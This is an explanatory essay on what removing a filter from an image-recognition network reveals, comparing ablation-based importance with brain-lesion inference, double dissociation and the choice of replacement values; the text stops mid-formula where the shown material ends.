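# What removing a filter from an image network shows: lesion inference and double dissociation applied to ablation-based importance

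## Filters, ablation and the claim to be tested

Filter ablation is a way of studying neural networks that recognise images. A researcher disables one of a trained network's filters (small grids of numbers that respond to patterns in the image), runs the network on a set of test images and records how far its accuracy falls. Often the researcher then draws a conclusion about what the filter does, for example that it helps with dogs more than with cars, or that it detects curves. Scientists who study the brain also infer function from damage, a practice that *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) dates back more than two hundred years. Whether a fall in accuracy supports a statement about what a filter detects depends on how the network works and on exactly what the statement is.

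### How a convolutional network classifies an image

Image classification means giving a picture one label from a fixed list. The standard version of ImageNet, a photograph collection used in much of this research, has a thousand labels and more than a million training images. A convolutional neural network classifies a picture by passing it through a series of layers, most of which consist of filters.

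The numbers in a filter are its weights. The computer lays the grid over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products and one constant (the bias), and stores the sum. It then shifts the grid by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The sums, arranged by their positions in the image, form a feature map, also called a channel.

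Take a patch of three rows and six columns in which 1 means bright and 0 means dark, a filter of three by three weights, and a bias of zero:

```
patch              filter         feature map
1 1 1 0 0 0        1  0  -1
1 1 1 0 0 0        1  0  -1       0  3  3  0
1 1 1 0 0 0        1  0  -1
```

At the leftmost position, the grid covers nine bright pixels. Its left column contributes 3 and its right column −3, so the sum is 0. At the next two positions, the right column lies over dark pixels and contributes nothing, so the sum is 3. At the last position, the grid covers only dark pixels and the sum is 0. The mirror image of the patch, dark on the left and bright on the right, would give −3 in place of 3. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges but not to horizontal ones, which would give 0 everywhere because the left and right pixels within each row would be equal.

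A person chose the weights in this example, but in a working network they are set by training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* demonstrates this on a small scale. Its code starts a two-weight filter at random values, compares the filter's output with that of an edge filter whose weights are 1 and −1, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. After ten rounds, one run had reached 1.04 and −0.93. In a full network, nobody supplies the desired feature maps. The training data contain only images and correct labels, and each filter ends up with whatever weights helped to reduce the errors in the network's predicted labels. Because no designer decided what a given filter should respond to, anyone who wants to know has to study the filter after training.

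The feature map then goes through a fixed function called a nonlinearity. Without it, the whole stack of layers would amount to one large weighted sum. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The filter above would still mark edges from bright to dark, but its response to edges from dark to bright would become zero. Many networks also shrink each map by keeping only the largest value in every small neighbourhood (max-pooling). The next layer's filters take these maps as input instead of the original pixels, with a separate grid of weights for each map, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

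*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces this design to the neurophysiologists Hubel and Wiesel, who found cells in the cat visual cortex that respond to bars of light at a particular place and angle. The approach became popular in 2012, when AlexNet, an eight-layer network, far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet. Two years later, Zeiler and Fergus visualized AlexNet's filters and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones (Barez, Wu et al., *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

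At the end of the network a few further layers turn the last feature maps into one number per class, the class score. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that answer is right:

accuracy = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

*Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2017) reports an accuracy of 57% for AlexNet on ImageNet. Accuracy is a coarse measure. Suppose removing a filter lowers the score for "bedroom" from 9 to 6, and the runner-up scores 5. The label is still "bedroom", so accuracy does not change, although the filter contributed a third of the score.

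### Pruning and ablation

Engineers wanted to know which filters a network could do without because large networks take a lot of computation to run. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) were concerned with phones and embedded sensors that have little computing power, and with web services that classify hundreds of thousands of images a second. Pruning means permanently removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. Removing a filter also removes its feature map and every grid in the next layer that worked on that map, so it saves computation in two layers.

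Li and colleagues removed the filters with the smallest sums of absolute weights. In VGG-16, a sixteen-layer network from Oxford, this cut computation by 34% on a set of small images in ten classes. After some retraining, the error rate was 6.60%, compared with 6.75% for the intact network. An engineer can also prune single weights, but *AgenticPruner* (2026) notes that this leaves scattered gaps that require specialised hardware, whereas a network that has lost whole filters runs on ordinary machines. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, pruned ResNet-50 and found that the number of units matching concepts people recognise held steady until they had removed more than 90% of the parameters.

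The size of a filter's weights is an indirect guide to what the filter contributes. Removing the filter and observing the effect is more direct. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. They replaced this measure with an approximation because the exact version required a complete pass through the training data for every unit. Abbasi-Asl and Yu later applied the direct version to filters and called it classification accuracy reduction (CAR).

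Mozer and Smolensky proposed their measure for both trimming a network and understanding it. A ranking is enough for trimming, because a filter that barely affects performance can be removed without knowing what it did. Understanding the network requires knowing what its filters do, yet researchers have often inferred this from the same number.

Ablation means disabling part of a trained network and measuring the change in its behaviour, with the aim of understanding the network. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, credit Newell with applying the term to technical systems. They distinguish this from a looser usage, now common in machine learning, in which an "ablation study" usually means building and training a model without some component to show that the component was worth adding.

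The stricter usage is modelled on the brain lesion, which is damage to a part of the brain. Lillian and colleagues explicitly compare ablation to removing small groups of neurons from the motor cortex one at a time, watching how behaviour changes, and inferring what each group did. Networks suit this method far better than patients do, because an experimenter can disable exactly one filter, test the network on the same images as before, then restore the filter and move on to the next. In both cases, though, the experimenter observes only how the rest of the system behaves without the part, and has to infer the part's function from that.

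Most of the classic ablation experiments on vision used convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2016, such as AlexNet and VGG. Vision models now also include transformers, which cut an image into patches and let the representation of each patch draw on all the others. Hütten and colleagues report that transformers now rival or outperform convolutional networks on visual benchmarks. A transformer's main layers have no filters that slide across feature maps, but an experimenter can still disable parts of the network. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) applies a method for convolutional networks to a vision transformer by treating the patches as positions and the hidden dimensions as channels. Inferring what a part does from the performance lost without it is the same step in both kinds of network and needs the same support.

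### Necessity, sufficiency, redundancy and selectivity

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. For example, a filter is necessary for recognising waterfalls if the network stops recognising them when the filter is turned off. A filter can be necessary for some images of a class and not others, so removing it may lower accuracy on that class without reducing it to zero.

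A part is sufficient if it can support the behaviour without the others. Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network with four inputs, A to D. Input A always matched the correct answer, so it would have been sufficient on its own.

Redundancy means that several parts carry the same information, so losing one changes little. In the same network, input B had a correlation of 0.6 with the answer, and training gave it a connection more than a third as strong as A's. Removing B made almost no difference because A already supplied everything B did.

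*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses that sufficiency does not imply necessity. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the case that matters most for ablation, in which two parts can each produce an effect alone, so disabling either one leaves the effect in place. Someone who tests the parts one at a time will see no change either time and may conclude that neither does anything. A drop in accuracy is therefore evidence about necessity, but the absence of a drop is weak evidence that a filter has no role.

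Selectivity is how much more strongly a filter responds to some inputs than to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured it by class:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the filter's mean activation on the class that excites it most and r its mean activation on all other classes. A filter that averages 0.9 on bedrooms and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that is active for a single class only scores 1.

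Selectivity is a property of the intact network, so an experimenter can measure it without removing any filters. In networks trained on small images in ten classes, Morcos and colleagues found that removing more selective filters tended to do less damage, with a correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage. They averaged the damage over all classes, which can hide a large loss in one of them.

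### Four claims

People draw at least four different conclusions from an accuracy drop. In order of increasing strength:

1. This network, on this test set, loses accuracy without the filter.
2. The filter matters more for some classes than for others.
3. The filter serves one function and not another.
4. The filter detects feature X.

An experiment by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, helps to distinguish these claims. They took a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and disabled a filter in its fifth layer that responded strongly to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%. With 200 test images per class, that is roughly 150 fewer correct classifications out of 73,000. Claim 1 reports only this measurement, for this network and these photographs. A test set with fewer beds could give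 a different figure.

The loss was very uneven across classes. Accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. These two classes, out of 365, accounted for about 76 images, or roughly half of the net loss. This is the kind of evidence needed for claim 2. The worst of 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, but the damaged classes here were also ones whose pictures tend to contain beds, and chance would not easily produce that match.

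Claim 3 is stronger than a claim of uneven damage, because it implies that the filter has no role in something else. Hütten and colleagues made this kind of argument about DETR, a transformer that draws boxes around objects and names them. They disabled up to half of its query embeddings, which are learned vectors from which the model works out its candidate boxes. The score for placing boxes fell by as much as 9 points and the score for naming objects by about 5, which they took as evidence that the embeddings mainly serve localisation. But both scores fell, and a point on one scale need not equal a point on the other. Hütten and colleagues had also expected ablation in general to hurt box placement more, because of how its metric works. The larger loss could come from box placement being a more fragile task. Neuroscientists have long dealt with this problem by looking for a double dissociation,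 which requires a second part whose loss harms the sturdier task and spares the fragile one.

The detection claim, number 4, requires both that the filter respond to the named feature and that the network use the filter to detect it. Accuracy drops are mainly evidence about the second requirement. Removing a filter for pillows, or for the folds of a quilt, might well reduce accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms in much the same way as removing a filter for beds. Zhou and colleagues could call theirs a bed filter because they had also looked at the images that activated it most. Removing another of their filters reduced accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, and few people would guess from those three classes that it responds to trade signs on a white background.

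Researchers do move from the first of these claims to the last in a few sentences. Abbasi-Asl and Yu found that most of the filters whose removal least reduced AlexNet's accuracy were selective for colour, and concluded that shape is often of primary importance for recognising objects. They started from drops in accuracy and ended with a claim about what kind of visual information matters. Each step between the two needs its own evidence. For the step from damage to function, the longest record of successes and mistakes comes from the study of injured brains.

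## How neuroscience argues from damage to function

A stroke or head injury can cause prosopagnosia, in which people can no longer recognise faces but still see other things well enough. Researchers have argued for decades about whether this shows that the brain has separate mechanisms for faces, and their debate has identified many of the ways that inferring a function from a deficit can go wrong.

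### The argument from a lesion

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. A person with a lesion in area A does badly at task X.
2. The person did X normally before the lesion.
3. The lesion did its harm by removing something that A contributes to X.
4. So A contributes to X in the healthy brain.

Testing the patient settles the first premise. The second is usually an assumption, because few patients had their face recognition tested before their stroke. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls the lesion method quasi-experimental because earlier problems, such as small unnoticed strokes, could account for part of the deficit. Researchers who ablate a filter don't need this assumption, because they have already measured the intact network. The third premise is hard to establish in both brains and networks, because damage can lower a score in many ways.

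Even a sound argument of this form shows only that area A contributes to X, and A may contribute to many other functions too. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, separates two questions in the work of Hans-Lukas Teuber, the psychologist who introduced the double dissociation in 1955. The first is whether X depends on area A and not on other areas (localisation), and the second is whether area A serves only X (dedication). People who say that a region is "for faces", or that a filter is "for beds", are usually claiming both.

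### Why one deficit proves little

Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, published in 1930, show how a single deficit can mislead. Rats that had learned to discriminate brightness lost the habit only after injury to one part of the cortex, the area striata. Rats that had learned a maze lost that habit after injury to the area striata or to any other area of the same size. An experimenter who damaged only the area striata and tested only the maze could easily have decided that the maze habit was stored there. Teuber concluded that a lesion large enough to cause symptoms might have both a specific effect that depends on its place and a general effect that depends on its size.

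To test whether a deficit comes from damage to a particular region, researchers compare the lesion with a similar one elsewhere in the brain. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* reports on people whose surgeons had removed part of the occipitotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain towards the back, during childhood. They recognised faces less accurately than both healthy people and patients whose surgery had spared that region. The patients with the region spared did about as well as the healthy group, so brain surgery in general cannot explain the deficit.

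Natural lesions are also hard to interpret because damage in one place tends to come with damage in particular other places. A stroke, for instance, kills the tissue that a blocked artery supplied. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) showed in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* that these patterns of damage cause the standard mapping method, which tests each point in the brain separately, to put functions in the wrong place. For the same reason, two deficits that occur together may reflect two separate functions located near each other. An experimenter who disables one filter at a time avoids this problem but still has to account for general damage.

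### What a single dissociation adds

The surgical patients did worse than the comparison groups on both faces and objects, but the groups did not differ on words. This is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. It makes some general explanations, such as poor attention or blurred vision, unlikely because they ought to affect reading too.

A single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task but spares another, may only show that the spared task was easier. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, who examined these inferences in a 1988 book, gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would conclude that the brain has a separate system for each. Lashley had found something similar in rats. Lesions of more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, but lesions of up to 50% left the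 habit of running a simpler maze intact. Teuber warned that a single dissociation might show only a "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization".

Shallice called such a result a resource artefact. A resource here is anything a system has in limited supply and that damage reduces, such as working neurons. Suppose one system, with 100 units of resource, recognises both faces and objects. Faces take 80 units and objects take 50.

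| Units left after damage | Faces (need 80) | Objects (need 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | normal | normal |
| 60 | impaired | normal |
| 40 | impaired | impaired |

A patient with 60 units left has prosopagnosia and recognises objects normally. The patient looks like someone who has lost a face system, but the brain in this example has no face system. Damage that impairs object recognition must leave fewer than 50 units, which is also too few to recognise faces, so no amount of damage to this system can impair object recognition and spare face recognition.

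Image classes can differ in the same way. If a network recognises bedrooms by a narrow margin and waterfalls by a wide one, moderate damage of almost any kind may make it fail to recognise bedrooms first.

### Teuber's second patient

Teuber's solution was to look for a double dissociation, which he defined as one patient doing normally on task I and badly on task II, while another patient, with a lesion in a different place, shows the reverse pattern. If task II were merely harder, the second patient should not do badly on task I and normally on task II. The second patient also shows that the lesion site matters, since damage in a different place did not impair task II.

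The reverse case can overturn a theory. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that information entered long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this view. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, he could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. On this theory, he had lost the extra step that long-term memory requires. Then Elizabeth Warrington described another patient, KF, to Shallice. KF could repeat only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material for the long term normally. Shallice told her that this was theoretically impossible, which was true only if long-term storage depended on the short-term store that KF had lost. Psychologists began to favour models in which information could reach long-term memory by another route.

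Teuber said that "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that this was too strong. A double dissociation rules out one particular rival explanation, but researchers dispute how much more it shows, especially whether it is evidence for separate modules.

For faces, the second patient is CK, who was studying for a postgraduate degree in history when a motor-vehicle accident injured his head while he was jogging in 1988. His eyesight remained sharp and he could copy drawings of objects, but he could not tell what they were, a condition called visual object agnosia. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997), in *What is special about face recognition?*, describe how he mistook a pen in a marble stand for a trophy until he touched it, and once left a cup of coffee undrunk because he could not pick it out from the other containers on the desk. He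 had previously known most of the aircraft in the Jane's reference books, but on a formal test he now identified them no better than chance.

His recognition of faces was another matter:

| Test | CK | Controls' mean | Controls' standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous faces, first set | 66 | 54 | 12 |
| Famous faces, second set | 53 | 54 | 13 |
| Famous people at unfamiliar ages (out of 50) | 32 | 30 | 10 |
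| Finding the "parents" of computer-blended faces | 78 | 79 | 8 |
| New faces, tested at once (out of 16) | 12.3 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| New faces, tested after 20 minutes (out of 16) | 11.7 | 11.1 | 1.6 |

The controls for the new faces were young adults. Moscovitch and colleagues counted a score as deficient if it fell two or more standard deviations below the controls' mean. This standard is lenient when healthy people's scores vary a lot. On the test with unfamiliar ages, a score of 11 out of 50 would not have counted as deficient, although no control scored below 14. CK's results don't depend on this leniency, because he scored near or above the average throughout.

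The other half of the double dissociation comes from people with prosopagnosia who can still recognise objects. According to Geskin and Behrmann (2017), in *Congenital prosopagnosia without object agnosia?*, a 1991 review by Martha Farah listed 27 such cases and 37 in which prosopagnosia came with some other recognition deficit. If faces were merely harder to recognise than objects, CK should not be able to recognise faces while failing with objects. If objects were harder, perhaps because people have so much practice with faces, the 27 should have trouble with objects too.

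CK's case also limits what one can say about the ability he kept, because more than one mechanism can contribute to a task such as recognising faces. When the experimenters turned faces upside down, or cut them up and moved the pieces apart, his performance fell far more than the controls' did. Moscovitch and colleagues concluded that healthy people use two systems on faces, and that CK had kept the one that takes in the whole upright face but lost the one that works from parts and also serves objects.

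CK's case does not quite meet Teuber's definition of double dissociation, which requires two different lesion sites. His brain scans showed little more than a hint of thinning on both sides. His case separates two abilities but does not show where in the brain either one is. In ablation, by contrast, the experimenter knows exactly where the damage is and has to work out which abilities it affects.

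### Crossed results and differences in degree

The example with 80 and 50 units treated each task as either normal or impaired. Real scores fall gradually, and Shallice showed that a single resource can then produce something that looks very like a double dissociation. Suppose that face recognition declines in step with the resource, while object recognition withstands mild damage and then collapses:

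| | Units left | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70 | 70% | 95% |
| Patient B | 30 | 30% | 10% |

Patients A and B have damage to the same system, but B has more of it. A is much better with objects than with faces, and B is better with faces than with objects, so examining each patient separately would show two opposite dissociations. Comparing the patients with each other reveals the shared damage, because A outscores B on both tasks.

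Results are crossed when patient A does better than patient B on one task and B does better than A on the other. A single resource cannot produce this pattern, provided that losing some of it never improves performance. If A outscores B on objects, A must have more of the resource left, but then B could not outscore A on faces. Shallice therefore treated the comparison between patients as the one that rules out a resource artefact.

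Davies concludes that the crossing between patients, where each outscores the other on one task, matters more than whether each patient's better score falls in the normal range. Suppose that, with a cut-off of 80 on both tasks, patient A scores 95 on faces and 79 on objects, and patient B scores 60 on faces and 81 on objects. Each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, as Teuber required, and each has a large gap between the two scores. But the patients differ by only 2 points on objects, which could easily be chance. If object recognition falls a little with mild damage and then levels off, a single resource can account for all four scores.

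For ablation, this means comparing the effects of two lesions on one task, then comparing them again on the other task. Asking whether one lesion hurts X more than Y is less informative. The ablations of DETR by Hütten and colleagues, which lowered the score for placing boxes more than the score for naming objects, are an example. The more informative comparison would need a second lesion that harmed naming more than the first did and harmed box placement less. It also wouldn't require a point on one scale to equal a point on the other, because it compares each score only with itself.

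### What cognitive neuropsychology assumes

Cognitive neuropsychology uses patients with brain damage to test theories of how the healthy mind works. Its practitioners usually drop Teuber's requirement about lesion sites because they study the mind's components and don't need to know where in the brain each one is. They make other assumptions instead, the most basic of which is that the mind has somewhat independent components, so damage can affect some of them separately.

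Another assumption is that brain damage can impair or delete components and the connections between them but cannot add new ones. Alfonso Caramazza called this transparency in 1986, and Max Coltheart called it subtractivity. If damage could add components, a patient's remaining abilities might come from a system that formed after the injury and that healthy people do not have. The assumption still allows patients to use intact components in unusual ways. CK, for example, used his intact perception and reasoning to identify objects by noting their separate parts and working out what they might form, which is how he arrived at the trophy. Lasting recovery is harder to reconcile with the assumption.

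Caramazza also assumed universality, meaning that all healthy people have the same components with the same connections, even if the components work better in some people than in others. A double dissociation in patients always involves two people, so if CK's visual system had been unusual before his accident, we could learn little about anybody else by comparing him with someone who has prosopagnosia. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, listed differences between people before injury among the possible artefacts of single-case research, along with unequal resource demands and the reorganisation of functions.

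The universality assumption applies to people before their injuries, and two injuries are rarely alike. Caramazza therefore objected to averaging patients' scores. If half of a group has lost component P and the other half has lost component Q, the average matches none of the patients. This is why the field relied so heavily on single patients such as HM, KF and CK.

These assumptions are easier to satisfy in artificial networks. If an experimenter disables a filter and leaves the remaining weights alone, the network gains no new parts. Retraining the network afterwards, as Li and colleagues did when they pruned VGG-16, changes the remaining weights, so this is no longer guaranteed. The experimenter can also make the two lesions in separate copies of one network, which were identical before the damage. The universality assumption is then needed only to apply the result to other networks.

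### Deciding that a deficit is real

A patient's score is hard to interpret without knowing how much healthy people's scores vary. The usual rule counts a score as a deficit if it is at least two standard deviations below the mean of healthy controls. If healthy people's scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% of them would score that low. But the rule treats the controls' mean and standard deviation as exact, even though they are often estimated from only a dozen people.

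John Crawford and David Howell modified the t-test to allow for this. *Genetic contributions to visuospatial cognition in Williams syndrome*, which used the test on two patients, describes it as a way to compare one person with a group of fewer than 50. The formula is

t = (x − m) / (s √((n + 1) / n))

where x is the patient's score, m and s are the controls' mean and standard deviation, and n is the number of controls. With 12 controls averaging 50, a standard deviation of 5 and a patient who scores 40, t is −1.92. With 11 degrees of freedom, about 4% of healthy people would score that low. The patient looked like a one-in-43 case and is closer to one in 25.

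A dissociation needs more than a deficit on one task and none on the other. Gerlach, Klargaard and Starrfelt (2016), in *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, point out that someone who scores 2.01 standard deviations below the mean on faces and 1.99 below on objects would meet that definition, even though the two scores differ by only 0.02 standard deviations. They also note that failing to find a deficit does not prove that performance is normal. Crawford and Paul Garthwaite's Revised Standardized Difference Test therefore checks whether the difference between the patient's two scores is unusually large compared with the differences among controls.

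Whether a gap between a patient's two scores is unusual depends on how strongly the scores correlate in healthy people. Suppose a patient is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean on faces and 1 below on objects, a gap of 1.5. Ignoring the correction for small samples, the standard deviation of such gaps among controls is √(2 − 2r), where r is the correlation between the tasks. If the tasks are uncorrelated, this is 1.41, and the patient's gap is unremarkable. If r is 0.8, it is 0.63, and the same gap is more than two standard deviations.

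Researchers call a dissociation classical if the patient has a deficit on one task, has none on the other, and shows an unusually large gap between the two. They call it strong if the patient has deficits on both tasks but one is disproportionately worse. Running many such tests will produce some dissociations by chance. *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* describes 56 tests, for which the researchers lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0009. A layer of 256 filters and a list of 365 classes give 93,440 filter-class pairs to test.

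### How often do faces dissociate from other things?

Formal tests have made pure deficits look less common. Gerlach and colleagues studied ten people with developmental prosopagnosia, who have had trouble recognizing faces all their lives without known brain damage. None showed a clear dissociation between faces and objects, and those with worse face recognition also tended to do worse with degraded pictures of objects. Geskin and Behrmann reviewed the published cases of lifelong prosopagnosia from 1976 to 2016 and found 238 with adequate data on object recognition. Of these, 191 (80.3%) had trouble with objects as well, and 47 (19.7%) had trouble only with faces.

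Differences between the tests cause part of the disagreement. In a face test, patients usually have to identify a person, while in an object test they often only have to say whether something is a car or a shoe. A patient who passes the object test might have failed if asked to tell one car from another. Antonio Damasio and colleagues proposed that prosopagnosia is a general difficulty with telling apart members of the same category, but Moscovitch and colleagues cite people with prosopagnosia who could still distinguish individual glasses, cars or sheep. A double dissociation still rules out the single-resource explanation when the tests are unequal, but the mismatch makes it unclear which ability each patient has lost.

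A larger challenge concerns the textbook double dissociation between pure alexia, a loss of reading that leaves writing and speech intact, and prosopagnosia, a loss of face recognition. Most of the evidence for it came from patients selected for their symptoms. Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021), in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, instead chose patients by the location of their damage. They recruited 64 people who had had a stroke in the territory of the posterior cerebral artery, which supplies the back of the brain. The stroke was on the left in 32, on the right in 23 and on both sides in 9. The patients and 46 controls of similar age took matched tests of words, objects and faces, with four tests for each.

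| Domains with a deficit | Patients |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| All three | 22 |
| Two of the three | 15 |
| Words only | 6 |
| Objects only | 0 |
| Faces only | 0 |

Five of the six patients with a deficit only for words also met the stricter criteria for a classical dissociation from both faces and objects. Differences in degree were far more common. Of the 43 patients with any deficit, 34 had a significant gap between at least two domains, usually because their performance with words was disproportionately worse.

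Unlike the famous single cases, the series shows how many similar patients lack the pattern. A report on one striking filter from a layer of hundreds likewise omits how many other filters lack it. Even if such cases are rare, one sound reverse case is enough to rule out a single resource. The 22 patients with deficits in all three domains typically had larger lesions, which could have damaged several mechanisms at once, so their deficits do not show that one mechanism serves all three. Rice and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that some patients with rather small left-sided strokes also had deficits in all three domains.

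The absence of deficits confined to faces is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lateral fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain that other studies have found critical for faces, was not consistently damaged in these patients. It may lie on the border between the territories of two arteries, where this kind of stroke often causes no damage. Deficits were also easier to detect for words than for faces or objects. Healthy adults read single words so easily that the controls hardly varied, so a slight slowing counted as a deficit. Normal scores for faces and objects varied more, so a patient had to do much worse to be counted as impaired.

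Robotham and Starrfelt, who both later worked on the 64-patient study, had already defended the dissociation in *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury* (2017). They were responding to David Plaut and Marlene Behrmann, one of the researchers who had tested CK. Behrmann and Plaut had proposed that words and faces share a network across both hemispheres, and predicted that anyone with pure alexia would have some trouble with faces and anyone with prosopagnosia some trouble with reading. Their four patients with alexia and three with prosopagnosia fitted the prediction. Robotham and Starrfelt objected that the groups were very small and noted that an earlier paper had described one of the three prosopagnosia patients as having a form of object agnosia.

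They then reviewed 15 studies published since 2004. The evidence for normal reading in prosopagnosia was good. In one study, four of five patients were normal in speed and accuracy on all seven reading tests. Another patient read text at 364 words a minute. Ten people with lifelong prosopagnosia read normally, and a statistical test confirmed the dissociation. The evidence for normal face recognition in people who had lost the ability to read was weaker. It included two single cases, one of which was checked for face recognition only with a rather crude 25-item test. In a group of 19 patients with reading problems or damage on the left, about half had some trouble naming faces.

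Most of this evidence points in the same direction, so the explanation could be that faces are harder to recognize than words. Robotham and Starrfelt found that explanation counterintuitive, because face recognition is innate and reading is learned. But whether a skill is innate or learned does not determine how hard it is to use later, and the controls in the later series read single words almost without effort.

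Five patients in that series had a classical deficit for words, which supplies the missing direction of the dissociation. One patient, with damage on both sides of the brain, had the opposite profile and did disproportionately worse with faces and objects than with words. All six took the same tests, which is rare in this literature, so the case for a crossed result between words and faces on a single set of tests rests on these six patients. The published analysis, however, compares domains within each patient, whereas Shallice's criterion compares patients within each domain.

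## Choosing how to remove a filter and what to compare the damage with

Different methods of ablating the same filter can produce very different drops in accuracy. The usual methods all remove the information the filter carried about the image, but most also disturb the network in ways unrelated to that information.

### Six ways to disable a filter

| Method | What the next layer receives | What else it disturbs |
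|---|---|---|
| Delete the filter and its outgoing connections | Nothing, which has the same effect as zeros | The filter's average contribution disappears too |
| Set its incoming weights and bias to zero | Zeros, or some other constant if batch normalisation follows | The average contribution disappears or changes |
| Replace its output with zero | Zeros | The average contribution disappears |
| Replace its output with its mean | The filter's average output | The filter may rarely or never produce this value |
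| Use its output on another image | A realistic map from the wrong image | The map adds false information |
| Use an optimised constant | The constant that does the least harm | As little as any constant can |

Li and colleagues deleted filters when they pruned VGG-16. A grid in the next layer contributes nothing when applied to zeros, so deleting a filter gives the same predictions as setting its feature map to zero. CAR, which scores a filter by the accuracy lost when it is pruned, therefore includes the loss of the filter's average contribution. Zhou and colleagues set a filter's weights and bias to zero, while Morcos and colleagues left the weights alone and held the feature map at zero.

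*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls a method total if the replacement value does not depend on the image. All six methods in the table are total. Adding random noise to a filter's output is not total, because part of the original signal survives.

### A filter that always outputs 5

Suppose a filter outputs about 5 at every position of every image. Nobody could tell a bedroom from a waterfall by looking at its feature map. A filter in the next layer adds up contributions from this map and many others. If its weights for this map sum to 0.4, the map contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2 every time. The last three columns show the next-layer filter's output after ReLU:

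| Image | Sum from the other maps | Intact | Filter zeroed | Filter at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

Zeroing the first filter stops the second from distinguishing the three images. Every other filter that takes the map as input also loses a constant from its sum, so accuracy may fall a long way. Replacing the first filter's output with its mean has almost no effect. If the output varies between 4.9 and 5.1, the sums in the next layer change by at most 0.04.

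The constant 5 works like a bias, so an engineer could delete the filter and raise the next filter's bias by 2 instead. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) points out that scoring units by the effect of removing them fails for units with constant output, because the constant can be moved into the next layer's bias and the unit deleted without harming the network. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) does the same for neurons whose output varies little, using their mean output as the constant.

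A large drop in accuracy from zeroing is still good evidence that the network does worse without the filter. It gives little support to a claim about what the filter detects, because that claim is about how the filter's output changes from one image to another.

### Biases and batch normalisation

Setting a filter's weights and bias to zero does not always silence it. In the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues used, the result is a map of zeros, because ReLU and max-pooling turn zeros into zeros. Many other networks apply batch normalisation between the filter and the ReLU:

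y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here x is the filter's output, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation stored during training, and γ and β are learned numbers. Suppose μ = −3, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. The intact filter's normalised output, y, averages 0.5. With the weights and bias set to zero, x is always 0, so the "removed" filter still passes on y = 3/2 + 0.5 = 2 at every position of every image.

*Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) avoids the leftover constant by assuming that pruning a channel also sets its normalisation parameters to zero. *CR-SFP* (2023) calculates the constant in advance and merges it into the next normalisation layer, which makes the network faster but keeps the constant's effect. For an ablation experiment, the simplest solution is to set the feature map directly, after normalisation and ReLU.

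Normalisation in later layers causes another problem, because the stored means and standard deviations describe the intact network. *Soft Masking for Cost-Constrained Channel Pruning* (2022) notes that removing channels can shift these statistics considerably, especially when many are removed at once. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) removed 80% of the individual weights of ResNeXt-101, and its ImageNet accuracy fell below 4.1%. The remaining signals varied less, but each layer still divided them by the old, larger standard deviation. If every layer keeps 90% of the variance, only about 7% is left after 25 layers, and the last layers respond almost identically to every image. Restoring the signals raised accuracy to 78.9% without changing any trained weight, so most of the loss did not come from information held in the missing weights.

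Removing one filter disturbs a network far less than this, but the problem grows when researchers remove groups of filters. Recalculating the statistics also mildly repairs the network, so the accuracy drop is worth reporting both before and after recalculation.

### Which constant does the least harm?

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) sets out conditions under which the mean is the best constant. Loss is the error measure that training reduces. Suppose that, for each image, a small change in the filter's output leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation, and that the loss curves upwards at the same rate h for all images. Replacing the outputs a with a constant c then raises the average loss by about

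½h × average of (c − a)²

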